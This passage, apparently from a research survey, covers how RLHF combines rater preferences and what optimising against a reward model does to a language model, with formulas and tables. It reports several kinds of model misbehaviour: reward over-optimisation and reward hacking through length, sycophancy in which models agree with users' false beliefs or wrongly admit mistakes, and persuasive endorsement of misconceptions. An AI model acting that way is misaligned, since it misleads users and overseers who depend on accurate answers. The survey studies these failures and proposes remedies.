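Nash learning does not need to know who the raters are. It trains a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts how often people would choose each. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best against its strongest rival $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

When majority preferences form a cycle, this objective determines how often the model writes each answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. A model that meets the objective writes A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against this mixture.

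Despite its better worst-case guarantees, Nash learning doesn't protect a minority. In the example with 80 and 20 users, the trained model always writes the detailed answer, because that answer beats either rival by 80 to 20. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. The developer also can no longer score an answer without comparing it to another.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the ordinary reward model and change its loss function to get a different voting rule. One of their losses approximates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes:

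$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma\!\left(-\,\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right)$$

The loss is close to 0 when the scores agree with the rater's choice and close to 1 when they contradict it. A smaller τ makes the change between 0 and 1 sharper, so the total loss approaches a count of contradicted votes. In the earlier example, 55 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 90 of their votes on the three pairs, while the Bradley–Terry ranking, B, A, C, contradicts 100. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first, as most raters do.

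This loss is almost flat when the scores are badly wrong, so training barely corrects the worst errors, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss corrects them most strongly. The gap between two scores also no longer shows how divided the raters were.

The paper's other new loss is meant to reproduce the Copeland rule, but the mathematics does not show that it does. An and colleagues prove that it orders any single pair correctly, but so does the Bradley–Terry loss. As its curve sharpens into a step, this loss too counts contradicted votes, which is Kemeny's rule, apart from a small penalty on large gaps. The Copeland and Kemeny rules choose the same winner if one answer beats all the others head to head, but they can differ when there is a cycle. The tests used synthetic votes on five to nine options and no language model.

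### Whose preferences the data contain

These methods can only preserve differences that appear in the data, and the best-known public datasets vary a good deal. PRISM collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe, covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the best of four answers, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their education and country. The paper compares both with Anthropic's HH-RLHF:

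| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM averages only 20 people per country, and its demographically balanced part has 473 people in the United States and Britain. Community Alignment covers fewer countries, but its balanced part has 2,215 people. It also has more data on each person, which suits methods that fit personal weights. Many people judged some of the same prompts, so researchers can see how votes split on the same pair of responses.

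Even a balanced pool of raters can't reveal a preference that none of the answers satisfies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, nobody can choose a religious one, and the data will not show that anyone wanted it.

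The researchers looked for this problem in a separate survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with three handpicked answers and one default answer from Meta's Llama model. The handpicked answers varied along two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures: traditional versus secular values, and concern for security versus self-expression. People's preferences differed widely within every country. The 21 language models' English answers were nearly always secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

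The 41% probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, which removes evidence that people liked what a model normally writes. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the models' answers, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on answers whose values the researchers knew. The lack of variety is better established. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and security values 30% of the time.

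Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested the effect on training. GPT-4o labelled answers to PRISM's prompts according to a chosen value, and the researchers trained Llama models on the labels. The trained models reflected that value better than the untrained ones only about half the time with PRISM's original answers, but about 70% to 90% of the time with the more varied answers. Because GPT-4o was also the judge, the experiment shows that variety makes a preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the result. Community Alignment used varied answers of this kind.

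### Asking the public for rules

A developer can also ask people how a model should behave in general, and train it to follow the rules they agree on. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with Anthropic in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI and recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates and irrelevant ones.

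The researchers grouped participants by how they had voted, which gave two opinion groups, and scored each statement $s$ by what they call group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement's score is calculated by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.57. If 86% of both agree, it is 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own list of principles, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85% agreement in each.

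*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises written principles because the public can understand and debate them more easily than crowdworkers' choices, but objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this problem, since the larger group could not pass a statement that the smaller one rejected, but it did not protect a minority too small to form its own group. The result also depends on how participants were clustered. With three groups, the same cut-off would have required 90% support in each.

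Huang and colleagues used the public's statements as principles to train a model with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. In this method, a language model compares two answers against a principle, such as choosing the more respectful answer, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replace human comparisons about harm. Huang and colleagues also trained a second model on Anthropic's principles, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

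About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Raters found no clear difference in helpfulness and a small difference in harmlessness, but the paper's table and text label the harmlessness result inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

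The model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But its answers to political survey questions were two to three points less representative of Americans of every political leaning than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to take sides more often, as the principles about impartiality would suggest. People who want a chatbot to be neutral don't necessarily want it to share their opinions, so a model can follow the public's principles and still represent the public's opinions less closely. The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles, or specify what should happen when two principles conflict.

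OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) combined rules with comparisons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. They explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

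OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model then proposed changes to bring the Model Spec closer to participants' choices. Internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included revisions to the guidelines on political content, but OpenAI did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

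The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model that did the ranking, and its rankings could have matched people's for that reason alone. Participants also never saw the document or approved the changes based on their answers. OpenAI focused on preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

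### Shared defaults or personal models

The main argument for personalisation is that if each user had their own model, the 80 could have detailed answers and the 20 brief ones, with a score of 10 for everybody. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and that it is investing in personalisation and custom personalities. People who never open the settings will still get the default, and OpenAI says it wants the public's help in choosing defaults because they are powerful.

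Some decisions cannot be tailored to each person. For example, *Algorithmic Impact* tests its methods on people's views about who should receive a donated kidney, which can go to only one patient. Some of a model's answers also affect people outside the conversation. OpenAI's participants judged individual prompts, and its reviewers had to consider what those judgements could not show, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation.

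A personal model may also tell each user what they want to hear. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose an accurate answer and 27 choose one that flatters them. Pooled training moves the model towards the accurate answer for everyone. Training with personal reward models would move it towards the flattering answer for the 27, because only their own choices would count. Models trained on pooled approval already flatter users to some extent, and personalisation would remove one of the few limits on this. This is inferred from how the training works, which isn't enough to predict how large the effect would be in a real product.

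Shared defaults also carry a risk. Freedman warns that a widely used system with fixed values could hold back moral change, and asks readers to imagine one that engineers had built in 1956 and never updated. A developer would reduce this risk by revising the defaults with the public's help.

A sensible compromise is to personalise length, tone and level of detail, and keep common standards for facts and for requests that could harm other people. Some choices don't fit clearly into either group, such as whether to reply in religious terms to the user who is struggling with a loss. That choice is more than a matter of style, but a reply that suits the user's beliefs would do little harm to anyone else.

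### What developers use

Of these approaches, public input has the clearest link to deployed models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people also led to some changes in it. The public's influence is indirect, because OpenAI decides which proposals to accept and how to train on them. Anthropic has used its own written principles to train Claude, but the model that Huang and colleagues built with the public's principles was an experiment.

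The evidence for distributional reward models, MaxMin-RLHF, LoRe, variational preference learning, Nash learning and Differential Voting comes from research papers, several of which used only simulated raters. Developers publish little about how they combine preferences, so one of them could be using such a method without saying so. A chatbot's personality settings don't show that its developer uses one, because a developer can change a model's tone with written instructions, without a personal reward model.

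## What optimising against the pooled judgement does to a model

Whatever rule combines the raters' votes, training then pushes the language model towards the answers with the highest scores, and it pushes harder when the KL weight β is smaller. Take answers X and Y again, with 73% of raters preferring X, and suppose the reference policy writes each of them half the time. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective then gives

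$$\frac{\pi^*(X)}{\pi^*(Y)}=\left(\frac{73}{27}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the model writes X 73% of the time, which matches the raters. Halving β squares the odds, so X's share rises to 88%. At β = 0.1 the odds go to the tenth power, X's share passes 99.99%, and the minority's taste all but disappears. Smaller majorities go the same way under a weaker penalty:

| Raters who prefer X | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
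|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the last column shows what training pushes a model towards, not how InstructGPT behaved.

Amplification is welcome if X is correct and the other 27% of raters misread it. Even when the choice is a matter of taste, amplification gives more users the answer they prefer. A model that picks X at random 73% of the time and Y otherwise does this for about 61% of users (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with 73% for a model that always writes X. But users who prefer Y then never get it. Near-certainty also makes a model less useful for jobs that need a spread of answers, such as brainstorming or predicting how a population will respond to a survey.

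### Preference collapse and its repair

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of a minority preference "preference collapse". They attribute much of it to the reference policy. At β = 1, the trained model writes each of two answers as often as raters prefer it only if the reference policy wrote both equally often. If the reference policy wrote one answer, X, 1% of the time, the trained model would write X about 3% of the time, although 73% of raters prefer it. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise that to over 99%. Some value in between would give exactly 73%, but it would be a different value for the next pair of answers.

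The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the reason. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely. The finding is weaker evidence about opinions because it concerns two exact texts. A model could express a view often, in many wordings, and still give each wording a tiny probability.

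Their repair replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability out:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so the model reproduces the reward model's split regardless of the reference policy. Applied directly, the method produced gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and, without the reference policy, nothing keeps the model from writing them. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses between at each step, rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

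This version reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But Llama's answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its output became less varied by the researchers' entropy measure. The divergence compares two models, so a lower value doesn't show that the language model served people better. The researchers want the two models' preferences to match only on questions without a single correct answer, so a developer would need a way to identify those questions.

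### When a higher score means a worse answer

All of this assumes the scores are accurate, but a search for the highest score also finds answers whose scores are too high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a simple case of this. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Quality still rises under those assumptions, but in the paper's experiments it eventually fell.

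Measuring this with people would have needed a huge number of labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They checked the results with the gold model.

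With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$, and by twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. The researchers chose this formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

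Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

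Rater error can't explain the decline, because the gold model made every label and did so consistently. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found over-optimisation with noiseless labels, and more of it when the researchers added noise or used less data. Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

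Newer experiments use larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that two limits apply to the achievable gain. First, if the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and training can do no better than find the best of those, so the gain is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$.

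On this account, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the second ceiling by only about 40%. It also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak scores, while growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted far worse. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm did about as well as the predicted curve, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments used neither human raters nor full reinforcement learning.

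Larger reward models still help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Larger reward models gave better results on a test of chat quality, and the largest also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the smallest. But a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, did not reliably predict how well a language model would do after training against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with graders that reason in writing before giving a verdict. On validation tests, they do better than graders that answer directly, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model is trained against them. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation,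 though each round helps less than the last.

### The features that earn a high score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an open reward model with 435 million parameters to find out what it had learned. Both were trained on general datasets, but only the second was also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward score with the others held constant.

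Being harmless lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the first version and raised it by 2.09 in the second, on a scale running roughly from −8 to 6. Eloquence added 1.40 points in the first version and 0.81 in the second. The comparisons therefore taught the reward model much of what their designers intended, and reduced the reward for eloquence without removing it. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the model more likely to contradict the human choice. Other reward models have learned to favour agreement with the user.

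The second version contradicted the human choice on 26% of the pairs, including 8% that the first had got right. Some of those human choices may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Models can share a bias, so GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the two versions doesn't prove that the humans were mistaken.

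### Longer answers

The best-known side effect is longer answers, which start with the raters' preferences. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook, says that average users often prefer longer, more complete answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. He asked two versions of the open model Tülu 3 what RLHF is. The version trained only on demonstrations wrote four plain paragraphs. The version with preference training gave similar information but added a five-point numbered list, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, even though its training method included a control on length.

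The reward model can exaggerate what raters like. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, the language model trained against the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. The language model and training method were the same, so the difference comes from the reward model. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only length performed about as well as training against a learned reward model.

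Stronger optimisation can also make answers longer. When Xiao and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0.1 in ordinary RLHF, Llama-2-7B's answers grew from 108 to 131 tokens. A model penalised for length can still use other shortcuts, and the 2024 study of DPO found that such a penalty did not prevent over-optimisation and might even worsen it. Smaller models in that study also relied more on simple features such as length.

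### Less variety

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Researchers have since disagreed about which stage of training causes this.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the training data and the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learns to reason at length before answering, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety:

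| Version | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. Think's demonstrations came from only two other AI models. Instruct started from Think's narrowed version, but its demonstrations came from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that the loss was due more to the data than to the training method. Some of the DPO labels came from a GPT model and the final stage used verifiable rewards, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of human raters.

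Part of the loss of variety comes from models making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one programming task and 83% on a test of following instructions. On story prompts, the trained models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons judged by another AI model. Their stories used a more varied vocabulary but had more similar plots.

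Other evidence does suggest that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. But not every model loses variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the human data they are supposed to match.

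*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "typicality bias" for raters' tendency to favour familiar text. Even when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will therefore share the bias.

Optimisation can then make a tiny bias large. Suppose raters add $a\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to an answer's score because it sounds familiar. The optimum becomes

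$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+a/\beta}\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is now the score without the bias. Take two equally good answers that the reference policy writes 60% and 40% of the time, and let $a$ be 0.1. Raters would choose the more familiar one only 51% of the time, which few audits would notice. The trained model would write it 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.02. The bias comes from the raters, but most of its effect comes from the weak penalty.

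Models from different developers also resemble one another. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found very similar output across many model families and sizes. Raters' shared preference for familiar text could cause this, as could training on demonstrations copied from the same few AI models.

Some of the variety may be recoverable. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, which needs no retraining. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss on their own, but they tested switching off the model's reasoning, not asking for several answers at once.

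### Confidence and opinions

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Optimisation can worsen calibration without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose a reference policy gives an answer 70% probability and is right that often, and 70% of raters also choose that answer. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the same answer over 99.9% probability, but it is still right only 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows a change in this direction on a multiple-choice test, where the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was under 1 percentage point before post-training and about 7 points after it. The report does not separate the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of post-training.

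Raters are a more likely source of error in the confidence that a model expresses in words. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors in assertive answers, so a reward model trained on similar judgements may learn to score a firm tone above justified hedging.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the public's. Models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. The study also found, as Xiao and colleagues note, that models often assigned the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%.

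That second finding may have little to do with opinions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked for an even spread over several options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some questions, the favoured option was over a million times more likely than the alternative, and the usual randomness settings can't close a gap that large. A model that can't choose evenly between neutral options will give lopsided answers to a poll, even if its raters perfectly represented the public. The paper links the fault to instruction training and argues that it distorts any survey that uses models instead of people.

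This explains the extreme percentages better than it explains the political direction, which could still come from the raters, the guidelines or the demonstrations. The Olmo results also suggest that training data affects how far views narrow. On prompts from PRISM, many of them about contested topics, Instruct's answers became more alike in wording and position. Think's wording converged too, but its answers still contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or incoherence.

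### When style is worth having

Critics have called RLHF "just style transfer". Lambert replies that style is part of what people value and is hard to separate from content, since a book that retells known facts well can be a bestseller. He attributes the high ranking of Meta's Llama 3 on Chatbot Arena to a livelier personality and answers that were shorter and cleverer than its rivals'. Starling Beta rose ten places there after preference training. Its answers grew longer, but he thinks the extra length helped readers.

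He criticises models that gain only on automatic chat tests much more strongly. Around 2023 and 2024, several papers reported that small models had beaten GPT-4 on such tests, but few people went on to use those models. Two of the tests, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for response length. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO had improved human ratings of its model but lowered its benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team released a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of versions with higher chat scores.

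The defence of style is convincing when the answers being compared are equally accurate and the raters want what the eventual users want. A clear layout then saves the reader time, and a rater can judge it at a glance. The defence is much weaker when a polished answer wins because the rater didn't check it, or when the reader wanted two sentences. Developers can test for unchecked errors by having someone else check the facts, and for excess length by comparing answers of equal length. Even a style that passes both tests is only the one most raters prefer, and at a low β the model will use it with nearly everyone.

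## Flattery and persuasion learned from approval

Raters sometimes approve of an answer that is bad for the person who asked. A rater who believes a myth may prefer a reply that confirms it, and a rater in a hurry may accept a wrong answer because it sounds well argued. Training on such approval can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or flatters them even when this makes its answers less accurate. It can also make the model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

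### How often agreement wins

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often backed down when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to making a mistake on 98% of questions.

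To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data for 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

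Another test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Detail may explain much of this result, because the bare corrections gave no reasons, while the researchers had picked each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up. They were also judging answers to someone else's misconception, so their choices show how well a false argument convinces an outsider, not how much people like being told that they are right.

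Agreement is often the correct response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by classifying the user's claims as well as the answers. They had a language model grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer minus the share won by the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

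| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable answer won | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable answer won | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

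Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of that preference is harmless, since it includes cases where the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was especially strong when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. The researchers work at Meta, which also created Community Alignment, the dataset with the weakest preference for agreement. The gap was also smallest there when two other models did the grading.

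### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such preferences into more sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and then rescales. The share of answers that endorse the belief therefore changes by

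$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A(x,y),\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance on top is positive when endorsing answers have a higher average weight than corrections, among the answers that the reference policy already writes. Sycophancy on that prompt then rises, and otherwise it falls or stays the same. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β used here.)

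When the KL penalty is strong, the change is approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{endorse}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of endorsing answers under the reference policy and the two $\bar r$ terms are average scores. This is the first-order condition: under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if endorsing answers score higher on average than corrections. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user, so weak training barely affects it.

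The averages can mislead under stronger optimisation. Suppose the reference policy endorses a false belief 20% of the time. In the first case below, every endorsing answer scores 0.2 more than every correction, the gap that fits a 55% majority of raters. In the second case, corrections score 0, nine-tenths of the endorsing answers score −0.5, and the other tenth, which are unusually well argued, score 1.

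| β | Endorsements when all of them lead by 0.2 | Endorsements when a tenth of them score very well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99% |
| 0.02 | over 99% | over 99% |

In the second case, the average endorsing answer scores 0.35 less than a correction, and training at β = 1 reduces sycophancy. At β = 0.1, training increases sycophancy because the few persuasive endorsing answers become much more likely. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected a decrease.

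The tilt in the scores comes from comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues measure it by the average log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, endorsing answers score higher on average exactly when this number is positive. Raters can therefore favor the endorsing answer in most pairs while endorsing answers still score lower on average. For example, if raters prefer the endorsing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs and 2% of the time on a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.2, because the one large negative value outweighs the nine small positive ones.

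The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the bias toward agreeing with users is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a misconception will mark its correction as wrong. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are a riskier source of feedback than contractors who rate replies to other people's prompts.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. These reward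 models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but a model trained with PPO was still more sycophantic overall than it was before.

### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_{\text{endorse}}(x)}{m_{\text{correct}}(x)}\right\}$$

Here each $m$ is the average of the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers of that kind. In the first case in the table, the penalty is 0.2 at every β. In the second, it is zero at β = 1, where training already reduces sycophancy, and about 0.77 at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among all those that don't increase endorsement on the prompt. Because a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, they suggest using a single penalty for all prompts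 that contain a false belief.

The penalty brings endorsements back to the reference policy's 20%, so it leaves any sycophancy already in that policy. It also needs a program to recognise agreement during training. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a model can support a view through which facts it mentions. A model trained against a flawed detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting the best of several answers.

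### What was there before the raters

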